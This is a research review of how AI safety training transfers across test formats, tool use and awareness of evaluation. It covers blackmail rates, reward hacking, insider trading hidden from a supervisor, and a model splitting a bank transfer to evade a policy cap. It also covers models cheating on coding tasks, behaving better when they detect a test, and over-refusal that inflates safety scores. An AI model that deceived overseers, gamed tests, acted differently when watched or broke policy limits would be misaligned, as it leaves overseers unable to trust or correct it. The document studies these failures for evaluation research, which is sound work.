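These four results do not come from a single controlled experiment. The datasets differ in size, and even the weaker advice came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. Still, the rates differ much more between the columns than between the rows. On this test, the content of the responses mattered more than how closely the training prompts resembled the test prompts.

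Training on prompts close to the test prompts also made the test results less informative. It reduced misalignment on the test but not on separate automated audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the test, and the model's blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, though the two models differ in more than their safety data.

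Kutasov and colleagues think the original failures came mostly from a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. They argue that in situations this training did not cover, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text that includes many stories about dangerous AIs. In one sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved far more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that changing the name was enough to weaken the effect of safety training.

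If this explanation is right, changing what the model expects of AIs should also help. The researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Making the training data more varied also helped, for example by including chats with definitions of tools the model did not need.

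### OpenAI's midtraining experiment

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports much less transfer from a similar kind of text. The experiment was on midtraining, which comes after pretraining and before fine-tuning, but it is useful here because it used tests at several distances from the training text.

The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AIs choose the aligned action. They trained a second copy on the same amount of text about AIs that choose the misaligned action, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

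| Tests, from nearest to farthest | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions from which the documents were developed | Clear differences in the expected order, with the aligned copy best and the misaligned copy worst |
| Multiple-choice questions from an AI safety textbook | Smaller differences |
| Seven chat tests | Aligned and misaligned copies similar on five; both at least as good as the third copy on all seven |
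| Agentic tests, in which the model acts through tools over several steps | No significant difference on average |

The effect appears to fade with distance, but the tests also differ in format. In the nearest tests, the model chooses between two written options, while in the others it must write a response or act. The reasoning training may also have overwritten some of the effect, since the differences caused by the misaligned documents tended to shrink during that stage.

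In the chat results, stories about misbehaving AIs helped about as much as stories about well-behaved ones, and on one test they helped more. This is hard to explain if the benefit came from the lessons in the documents. OpenAI suggests that both sets may have made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, so that it learned good behavior more readily in later training.

The amount of text does not explain why Anthropic found more transfer, since its largest set of constitution documents was similar in size to OpenAI's, at over 300 million tokens. But Anthropic's documents described the character of the model it was training. Anthropic then used reinforcement learning to train the model for harmlessness, and the improvement persisted throughout. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI's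 aligned copy did better than its misaligned copy on only one chat test, blackmail, which was the behavior Anthropic measured most often.

### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

In a later OpenAI experiment, reinforcement learning had much broader effects. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes training a model for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. The researchers generated difficult conversations in 12 subject areas and wrote grading criteria for each. They replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing power.

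The trained model did better on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

For 20 tests, the paper also compares the models only on prompts that neither refused. Seven of these tests used new conversations to measure traits covered in the training, and their gains ranged from 14.7 to 23.4 points, with an average of 20. Results on the other 13 ranged from a loss of 0.3 points, on deception in the chain of thought, to a gain of 21.8 points, on cheating at impossible coding tasks. Their average gain was 6 points, and only the coding gain fell within the range for the trained traits. The training therefore helped most on tests closest to its data, but distance does not explain why the coding test improved so much more than the other 12.

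Leaving out refusals matters because 23.9% of the trained model's responses on the alignment tests were refusals, compared with 13.2% of the baseline's. On a set of anti-scheming tests, the trained model's refusal rate was ten points higher, but its score on prompts that neither model refused was only 0.2 points higher. Any larger improvement on those tests must have come mainly from refusing more often. On everyday chats, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

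The gains were also smaller on prompts from real use. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from production traffic, and their average gain was 3.6 points, which implies an average of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Part of this gap could be a floor effect, if the production prompts caused fewer failures before fine-tuning.

To test whether the conversations themselves caused the improvement, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The training prompts were equally far from the tests for both models, so the difference came from what the training rewarded. Anthropic's rewriting experiment also suggests that training prompts alone do not determine how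 far an effect spreads.

### Health training and coding tests

Another model in the same study produced the result that is hardest to explain by distance. Jagadeesh and colleagues limited the 5% of new training data to conversations about health, then ran 19 evaluations on other subjects. The model improved on 17 of them, 14 significantly, and became significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points.

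The largest of the four gains that the paper describes in detail was on impossible coding tasks, where the score for not cheating rose by 26.4 points. The score on a general misalignment test rose by only 3.7 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Based on subject and format, one would expect the opposite order, because the general test covers harmful advice and false statements in chat, among other failures, and resembles conversations about health much more than a coding task does.

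Some of the contrast comes from the choice of effect measure. The next table treats each score as the share of acceptable responses.

| Test | Score | Gain | Reduction factor | Log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating at impossible coding tasks | 13.6% to 40.0% | 26.4 points | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Deception in the chain of thought | 59.5% to 66.3% | 6.8 points | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Questions about the model's own goals and values | 94.0% to 98.3% | 4.3 points | 3.5 | 1.3 |
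| General misalignment | 84.0% to 87.7% | 3.7 points | 1.3 | 0.3 |

The coding gain is seven times the general misalignment gain in percentage points, but the reduction factors are nearly the same. The baseline score on general misalignment was 84%, so it could rise by at most 16 points. In log-odds, the coding effect is still almost five times as large.

Sampling error could explain a small part of the gap. A p-value of 0.27 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +10 points for the general misalignment gain. The true gain could be zero or much larger than 3.7 points, but it is unlikely to be close to 26.

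The size of the coding gain may also depend on how researchers measure cheating. For the model trained on all 12 subject areas, the score on impossible coding tasks rose by 21.8 points when neither model refused. In a separate analysis of how easily a monitor could detect misbehavior, the two models cheated on such tasks at nearly the same rate, 49.7% and 47.3%. The health-trained model's coding result may be just as sensitive to the measurement.

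Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that the tests may be closer to the training data than they look, because deception, cheating at code and false statements about health could all depend on one underlying tendency toward honesty. This is plausible because a good health adviser admits what it doesn't know, and a model given an impossible coding task can avoid cheating by admitting that it can't finish. The coding test may therefore have been close to the training data in the type of failure it measures.

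Distance between the training prompts and the test prompts can explain any result if the distance is inferred from the gain after fine-tuning. If a large gain is taken to show that the prompts were close, and a small gain that they were far apart, the explanation predicts nothing. It can be tested only if someone measures the distance without looking at the gains.

### Measuring distance independently

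In most studies of safety training, researchers judge by eye how far the test prompts are from the training prompts. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe their evaluations as "progressively more out-of-distribution", and OpenAI's midtraining study arranges its tests similarly, but neither calculates how far each test is from the training data. Two other groups have measured distance using a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

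Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, studied this distance for harmful fine-tuning. They averaged a model's activations on the training prompts before fine-tuning, then measured how far the activations on each of 822 test prompts were from that average. After training the model on insecure code or bad advice, they scored its responses for harmfulness. Responses tended to be more harmful when the test prompt was closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before the harmful training, the correlation was only −0.07.

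These figures overstate how well distance predicts the response to a single prompt. The researchers averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the layer of each model that gave the best correlation. Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. When Li and colleagues paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to them, the harmfulness of the responses often changed, but its correlation with distance was between −0.23 and 0.07. Their measure seems to predict harmfulness when prompts differ in subject, but not when they differ only in wording.

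They also changed the form of the training data while keeping its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into code that gave the same advice, and insecure code into conversations that recommended it. On average, this cut the rate of misaligned answers to standard questions by about half. Datasets with the same content can therefore affect a model's answers to other questions very differently, so the subject of the training data is a poor predictor of its effects.

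Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied training that is closer to safety fine-tuning. They took values from Anthropic's constitution, trained separate copies of four base models on one value at a time, and measured how each copy's behavior changed on 66 values. The tests were scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. If a is a model's score on a value before training and a′ its score afterwards, the effect is

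(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the score rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls.

For a score that rises, this is the share of the gap between the starting score and the maximum that training closes, so a score that starts near the maximum is not penalized for having little room to rise.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects from how similar the values were before training. Comparing written descriptions of the values was almost useless, giving a rank correlation of 0.05 with the actual effects. Comparing the base model's activations on responses that supported or opposed each value worked much better. The best of these methods reached 0.45, where the highest possible correlation for a method of this kind was about 0.89, but most of the variation remain­ed unexplained.

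The result for written descriptions is a reason for caution about labels such as "out-of-distribution", because a reader who judges distance from the names of two tests has little more information than a written description gives. However, Liu and colleagues compared values rather than sets of prompts, and Li and colleagues studied harmful training, so neither result shows how well activations would predict the effect of ordinary safety fine-tuning on ordinary safety tests.

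Another possible measure of distance is whether two tests rank existing models in the same order. Across 13 OpenAI models, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores for their beneficial traits had a rank correlation of 0.84 with scores on DeceptionBench, a test of deceptive behavior, but an average of only 0.25 with the alignment tests as a whole. If a higher correlation means a shorter distance, training on the traits should most improve scores on the tests that correlate most strongly with them. Correlations from 13 models are imprecise, but they don't depend on the training experiment, so researchers could use them to test fairly whether distance explains the differences in measured effect.

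### Published test prompts

A widely copied test prompt can end up in the training data of later models, which may then respond differently to its exact wording than to a paraphrase. One example is a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn published, in which GPT-4, under pressure to make money, traded on inside information and hid this from its supervisor. Other researchers later wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, 50 each that were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. They gave each variant to a range of models 100 times.

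Llama 3.3 assisted with insider trading in more than 85% of its responses to the original prompt, but in only 1% of its responses to shorter versions. Qwen 3 never did so on the much shorter versions, but did about 30% of the time on the slightly shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 never did so on any version. The higher rates on prompts closer to the original are surprising, because one might expect developers to have trained their models to handle a famous test prompt well. The models may have learned the misbehavior along with the prompt, from text that described what GPT-4 did.

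Prompt length explains part of the pattern. Llama 2 also failed more often as the prompts approached the original's length, and it kept failing on much longer ones, but its results on the original were similar to those on other prompts of that length. Only some newer models gave unusual results on the original, which fits the idea that they had seen it in training.

Selection is another possible cause. The original prompt was chosen because it had already made a model misbehave, but the variants were not chosen for that reason. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording harmful requests can change failure rates enormously, so a prompt's failure rate could differ from that of its paraphrases even if no model had been trained on it. Whatever the cause, a test of safety training on Llama 3.3 would start from a baseline failure rate above 85% if it used only the original prompt, but about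 1% if it used a short paraphrase instead.

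## Answer format, conversation and tool use

A model may handle a request safely in one format but not in another. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave models a policy that capped each bank transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting a payment to get around the cap. In one example, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer. The model declined in chat because of the limit, but when it had a transfer tool, it announced two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice.

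Most safety tests use one of three forms.

| Form | What the model produces | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice item | One of the listed options | Whether the option matches an answer key |
| Chat message | Free text | Whether the text is harmful, dishonest or a refusal |
| Step in a tool-using task | Text, a tool call or both | Whether the call breaks a rule |

A tool call is short, structured text that names a function and its inputs, and other software then runs the function. Safety training on chats makes sentences such as "I can't help with that" more probable after a harmful request. In a tool-using task, the model could instead begin a function call. The chat examples never directly made such calls less probable, so any effect on them has to carry over from the chats. Multiple-choice items differ from both because the model only has to recognize an acceptable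 answer, not write one.

### Prompt templates

In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that fine-tuning can tie a model's behavior to the form of a prompt. They studied prompt templates, the fixed text that a developer wraps around each user's message. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 2-Chat on school mathematics with each template, then tested every copy with all the templates. To measure safety, they sent 400 harmful requests and counted the responses that GPT-4 gave the worst score for harm.

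| Template in fine-tuning | Template in the test | Mathematics score | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Safety prompt | 6.5% | 0% |
| Safety prompt | Safety prompt | 33.5% | 18.1% |
| Plain chat | Safety prompt | 30.0% | 1.1% |

When the prompt template changed between fine-tuning and testing, the model kept 87% of its gain in mathematics but only 6% of the rise in harmful responses. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning without a safety prompt and adding one at deployment.

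For safety fine-tuning, the same tendency is a drawback, because the developer wants the effect to carry over. In an experiment close to this case, they mixed examples of refusals into the mathematics data, and harmful responses fell almost to zero on benchmarks with requests in a similar style. But on 100 prompts that combined a mathematics problem with a harmful request, the rate of harmful responses was still high, although the original model had resisted nearly all of them.

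Later studies extended the idea from templates to system prompts and tools. For example, Dubiński and colleagues recently found that asking for answers in the form of a Python string brought back misbehavior that seemed to have disappeared.

### From refusing in chat to acting with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a plain chat version and a version with tools. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as a request for protected health data or an approval field filled in with "skip_approval".

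Their main measure is the share of requests the model refused in chat that led to an unsafe call when tools were available. The last column of the next table, calculated from their published rates, gives the corresponding share for requests the model did not refuse in chat.

| Model | Requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, if refused in chat | Unsafe calls, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
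| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

If refusals carried over fully from chat to tool use, the third column would be all zeros. For Qwen3-14B, the third and fourth columns are so close that a refusal in chat barely predicts what the model will do with tools. For Llama, a refusal in chat is associated with half the rate of unsafe calls. The comparison is imperfect because the tool versions name specific tools, which makes them more direct instructions than the chat versions. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model, and these false positives matter most for the low rates at the bottom of the table.

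To find out why refusals fail to carry over, Gupta and colleagues compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless chat prompts. The average difference gives a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity that tends to accompany refusals. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available. In all five, it was weaker before unsafe tool calls than before safe ones. When a safe run and an unsafe run were paired at random, the unsafe run had the weaker pattern 76% to 86% of the time.

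The researchers then restored the pattern to its strength in chat. This prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but less than half in most models. Where it worked, it usually stopped the model from calling any tool at all, so a weaker refusal signal is only part of the explanation.

The effect of adding tools also depends on how the user presents the request. In the bank transfer tests, Yu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the policy in chat. With tools, it broke or tried to break the policy in 85% of cases when the user described the transfer as an internal adjustment, but in only 12% when the user described an emergency. Mistral 7B's violation rate for emergencies was 18% both with and without tools. Comparisons between chat and tool use are rough, because a violation in chat is a recommendation to break the policy, whereas a violation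 with tools is an attempted transfer.

### Models that avoid tools

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested newer and larger models and looked for contradictions between a model's text and its tool calls within a single run. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 ended 266 runs with a refusal, but it had made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them. Some of these 211 runs may be less contradictory than they look, because in most subject areas the benchmark counts any call to a tool with sensitive data as forbidden, and it scores the text only after the last call. A model that opened a record and then declined to pass it on would count as both refusing and making a forbidden call.

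A model can also have a low rate of unsafe calls because it seldom uses tools. With no added safety instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other five models. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

A system prompt that encouraged DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools raised its share of safe runs from 21% to 50%, because the model used tools less, for unknown reasons. Among runs with at least one tool call, the share rose only from 14% to 22%.

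Safety fine-tuning could create the same false impression. If training makes a model less likely to call tools, its rate of unsafe calls will fall even if it is no better at telling permitted calls from forbidden ones. Testers can check for this by comparing how often the model calls tools on harmless tasks before and after training. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama called a tool on 83% of harmless requests, while Command R7B, the safest model in their table, did so on only 40%.

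The system prompt matters as much as the tools. When Cartagena and Teixeira added an instruction to check that each action was authorized, the share of runs with a forbidden call fell from 69% to 27% for GPT-5.2, from 20% to 5% for Claude and from 79% to 62% for DeepSeek, without any training. A developer who measures safety fine-tuning with such an instruction in the prompt has a lower baseline and may find a smaller effect, as OpenAI did when it added a confirmation policy to its simulated office work.

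### Safety training and agentic tests

The tool-use studies by Gupta, Cartagena and Yu compare models that developers had already released. They show that a model's safety in chat can differ from its safety with tools, but not how much safety training changed either one.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. After safety training with ordinary chat prompts, the models behaved well on chat-like tests, but their misalignment persisted on agentic tasks. A developer who tested only in chat would therefore have concluded that the safety training had worked. More varied safety training reduced the misalignment on agentic tasks.

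In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the first part of this experiment with four open models. They described the available cheats to the models in the prompt, in about 70,000 synthetic documents, or in both. They didn't add a later stage of chat-style safety training, so the replication can't confirm that such training leaves agentic misalignment in place. It does show how much the rate of misalignment depends on the test. The next table gives four of the runs in which models learned to cheat.

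| Model and source of information | Standard questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, documents, first seed | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second seed | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 7B, documents and prompt | 4.4% | 10.5% | 3% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, documents and prompt | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

In the first three rows, the gap between the question tests and the colleague test is very large, although nobody had given these models chat-style safety training after they learned to cheat. A similar gap in a safety-trained model would therefore not prove that the training had failed to carry over, because the gap might have existed before the training. Only a measurement taken before training can show whether it did. The two scenario tests also produced different rates, so "agentic" is too broad a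 label to predict a rate.

Misalignment was inconsistent across the replication's runs. Many runs that learned to cheat showed little misalignment, and the two Olmo 7B runs with documents alone, which differ only in their random seed, had rates of 65% and 39% on the colleague test. Golechha and colleagues also used a stricter grader than the original study because the original grader had marked gibberish and confused answers from small models as misaligned, so their rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

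### Adding tools that the model does not need

Anthropic had a practical reason to study this problem because little of Claude 4's safety training involved tools. When Kutasov and colleagues ran a scaled-down version of their alignment training on a smaller model, the smaller model's rate of agentic misalignment fell only slightly and leveled off early.

To test whether more varied prompts would help, they then trained an early version of Claude Sonnet 4 with reinforcement learning on several mixes of prompts. In the original prompts, the user made a harmful request or attempted a jailbreak, and the system prompt was short or absent. The new versions kept the user's message but added tool definitions and a longer, more varied system prompt. Some of these system prompts described a situation that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request. The tools were never useful for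 the request, and a human user was always present, so the training still contained no agentic tasks.

The model improved faster on the agentic tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing when its training included the new versions. It is less clear how much this matters, because Kutasov and colleagues call the improvement "small but significant" in their results but write in their introduction that the same training "substantially reduced agentic misalignment". They present the result as curves over the course of training, so it is a difference in speed and doesn't translate into a single reduction factor. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

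One plausible explanation is that the original training let the model associate safe behavior with prompts that contain no tools. Adding tools to some harmful requests would weaken that association, even if the model never used the tools.

The form of the training prompts can't be the whole explanation, though, because Anthropic's dataset of advice on ethical dilemmas consisted only of chats and still improved results on the agentic tests. Its subject matter may explain why. Standard safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests from users, whereas the advice, like the agentic tests, dealt with harmful ways of reaching a goal. Comparisons between chat and agentic tests often change the type of failure along with the format, so it's hard to tell how much the format alone matters.

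Developers can also do safety training directly on agentic tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes training four models for safety on tasks in which they chose tools step by step. The models' developers had already given all four some safety training. The researchers then trained the models to be more helpful. They expected this to undo much of the safety gain, but 84% of it remained. This is evidence that the effect lasts in the setting where the models learned it, but it doesn't show whether the effect carries over to chat.

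Progress on one set of agentic tests may not extend to others. After reporting substantial progress on its original blackmail scenarios, Anthropic explored a broader range of simulated deployments and found other concerning behavior.

### Multiple choice, open answers and scaffolds

The largest study of test format is *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). A scaffold is software that organizes a model's work, for example by calling it several times or giving it tools. Gringras tested six leading models on four benchmarks, which measure social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether a model refuses the right requests. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored responses.

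| Setup | How it works | Average share of safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model answers in one call | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and optional tool use | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticizes the first answer | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | 68.6% |

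Only map-reduce made a large difference on average, partly because three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice and its splitting step usually dropped the answer options from the parts. When Gringras put the options back in a sample of 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

This led to a separate experiment on answer format, which used five models and 220 questions, each with a multiple-choice and an open-ended version. The last column below shows the factor by which failures, meaning all wrong or unsafe answers, fell when the options were removed.

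| Benchmark | Safe or correct, multiple-choice | Safe or correct, open-ended | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | 1.4 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | 1.4 |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | about 7 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | 0.6 |

The differences range from about 5 to 20 percentage points. On the bias questions, removing the answer options cut failures about sevenfold, which would be an impressive result for a safety intervention. That factor is imprecise because there were only about five failures among the 600 open-ended answers. The format also changed which model was least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 was on multiple-choice questions, with a score of 57.1%, but Claude Opus 4.6 was on open-ended ones, with a score of 75.0%, up from 42.1% on multiple-choice.

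A program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key, whereas a language model judged the open-ended answers, so a lenient judge could account for part of these gaps. An audit of 30 open-ended answers about bias found no sign of leniency, but that is a small sample from one benchmark. The gaps of 5 to 20 points are therefore differences between whole testing procedures, and the effect of format alone could be smaller or larger.

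The choice of scoring rule affected results even more in the main study. On the refusal benchmark, Gringras compared a language-model judge with a program that looked for keywords typical of refusals. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. An apparent drop of 14.2 points for DeepSeek under the keyword rule was a rise of 3.6 points under the judge, and an apparent information-leak rate of 39.3% fell to 4.4%. The keyword rule tended to misclassify long-winded reasoning as partial compliance. Safety fine-tuning that teaches a model to explain its decisions at length could trigger the same error, making the training look less effective than it was.

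The measured effect also depends on how a study scores answers that its program cannot read. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's score on the multiple-choice benchmarks fell by 14.7 points when Gringras counted these answers as unsafe, but by only 10.7 points with them left out.

### When averages hide the effect of a scaffold

Overall, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of scaffold only 0.5%. Each benchmark has its own definition of a safe answer and its own difficulty, so large differences between benchmarks are unsurprising. Scaffolds can still matter for individual models, because the 0.5% is an average over models, and effects in opposite directions cancel out.

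On the sycophancy benchmark, when models answered the same questions through map-reduce instead of directly, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 (from 49.0% to 32.2%) and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4 (from 11.0% to 29.8%). Averaged over five models, the change was only 0.4 points.

A possible reason is that the models split the questions differently. The questions include a description of the user. Opus repeated the user's politics, values or opinions in its sub-questions about half the time, and Llama did so a quarter of the time. Both models were more sycophantic when they repeated these details. This is a correlation and may not be causal, because the questions that lead models to repeat such details may also be the ones most likely to lead them to flatter the user.

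The study provides less evidence about agents that take real actions. Its ReAct scaffold offered only a calculator, a text search within the prompt and a scratchpad, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs for which Gringras had records. None of the benchmarks let a model do harm through a tool, so the small average effect of ReAct doesn't conflict with the large gaps that Gupta and colleagues found.

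Gringras compared released models with one another, not the same model before and after training, which is the main limit on applying the results to safety fine-tuning. A format can change every score without changing the measured effect of training. Suppose multiple-choice questions double any model's odds of failure, and training lowers the failure rate on open-ended questions from 10% to 1%. On multiple-choice questions, the rate would fall from 18% to 2%. Training would therefore reduce the failure rate by a factor of 10 on open-ended questions and about 9 on multiple-choice questions, and the shift in log-odds would be the same for both.

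To find out whether training works better in one format than in another, a tester needs to measure the rate of unsafe behavior in both formats before and after training, using the same grader throughout. The difference between the two formats' changes in log-odds then measures how much the effect of training depends on format. A tester who measures only after training can't distinguish a model that never had a problem in chat from one that training fixed there.

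## Models that recognize a test

The format of a prompt can also reveal that it is part of a test. Few real users send exam questions, or place a model in a fictional company and give it a secret it could misuse. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, training can lower the measured failure rate without improving the model's behavior anywhere else.

Evaluation awareness can mean that a model can identify tests when asked, that it mentions in its reasoning that it might be in a test, or that it acts differently when it detects one. Only the change in behavior alters the measured effect of training. If a model recognizes every test but behaves the same everywhere, its test results are as informative as those of a model that can't recognize any. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency evaluation invariance.

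### Splitting a measured reduction

Let a be the share of test runs in which the model believes it is in a test, whether or not it writes this down. Let v be its failure rate in those runs and u its failure rate in the others. Then

measured rate = a × v + (1 − a) × u.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 16% of the time when it doesn't, and training only raises the share of test prompts it recognizes from 20% to 90%. The measured rate of misbehavior falls from 13% to 2.5%, a factor of 5.2, but the model still misbehaves 16% of the time when it doesn't recognize a test. Two other kinds of training would give the same measured result.

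| What training changes | Awareness after training | Rate when unaware, before and after | Measured rate, before and after | Factor when unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only awareness | 90% | 16% to 16% | 13% to 2.5% | 1 |
| Both | 60% | 16% to 4.75% | 13% to 2.5% | 3.4 |
| Only behavior | 20% | 16% to 3.1% | 13% to 2.5% | 5.2 |

With 0 for before training and 1 for after, the absolute reduction splits into two parts:

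[a₀(v₀ − v₁) + (1 − a₀)(u₀ − u₁)] + (a₁ − a₀)(u₁ − v₁).

The part in square brackets is the improvement in behavior at the old level of awareness, and the last term is the contribution of rising awareness. In the table's second row, these are 9 points and 1.5 points. But an analyst could equally measure the change in behavior at the new level of awareness, which gives 4.5 points for behavior and 6 for awareness. Depending on which level is used, awareness accounts for 14% or 57% of the same reduction. Reporting u before and after training avoids this ambiguity.

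Estimating u is difficult because sorting runs by whether the output mentions a test can mislead. The scenarios that look most like tests may also be the ones most likely to elicit misbehavior. Researchers need to directly vary the model's awareness of being tested and measure how its behavior changes.

### Experiments that change awareness

OpenAI and Apollo Research edited the models' chains of thought in their anti-scheming study. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being in an evaluation, and rarer when they added it. The models' awareness of being evaluated also rose after the anti-scheming training, so it could account for some of the thirtyfold reduction in covert actions. This awareness rose after ordinary reinforcement learning for capabilities too, so it can increase without any safety training.

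*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a related experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The experiment used features (patterns of activity inside the model) that had become stronger during alignment training, many of them associated with tests or fakery. When the feature for fake or suspicious content was suppressed, the model said much less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more often. This is evidence that recognizing a test improves the model's behavior, though the same feature might also help it notice harmful requests, in which case suppressing it would increase misbehavior for reasons unrelated to tests.

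A simpler method is to tell the model that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that offered a forbidden shortcut and added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The table shows how often two successive Anthropic models took the shortcut.

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
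| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Reduction factor between models | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The newer model's improvement looks more than four times as large when the prompt announces a test. However, the two models differ in more than safety training, and peralice tried the announcement on only one task and calls the work very tentative. Other results in the same post are consistent with this. On peralice's set of tempting tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring program, and peralice's impression was that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

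In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in tests and in real use when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large one. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning.

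These findings may be compatible, because peralice's line mentioned agent behavior, which hinted at the test's purpose. But Fable 5.1 hardly responded to the same hint, so models must also differ in how they use such information. This complicates safety training, because a model can improve its score by getting better at guessing what a test measures, even if it recognizes tests no more often than before.

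### Awareness during o3's training

OpenAI and Apollo Research later looked at where in training o3's awareness of being tested came from. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a broader behavior they call metagaming, or reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the scenario's story. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, and its guesses about the scoring can be wrong.

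The model went through a stretch of reinforcement learning for capabilities before any safety training. During that stretch, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model stated that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, but metagaming rose on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain this rise, because in a test where the model could falsify safety logs, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

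In many of the alignment tests, misaligned actions either became more common or stayed at a similarly high rate during this period. This is only weak evidence that awareness does not reduce misbehavior. Even if awareness prevented all misbehavior, its rise from 2% to 20.6% would lower the average rate of misbehavior by only about 19%, a drop that other changes during training could easily hide.

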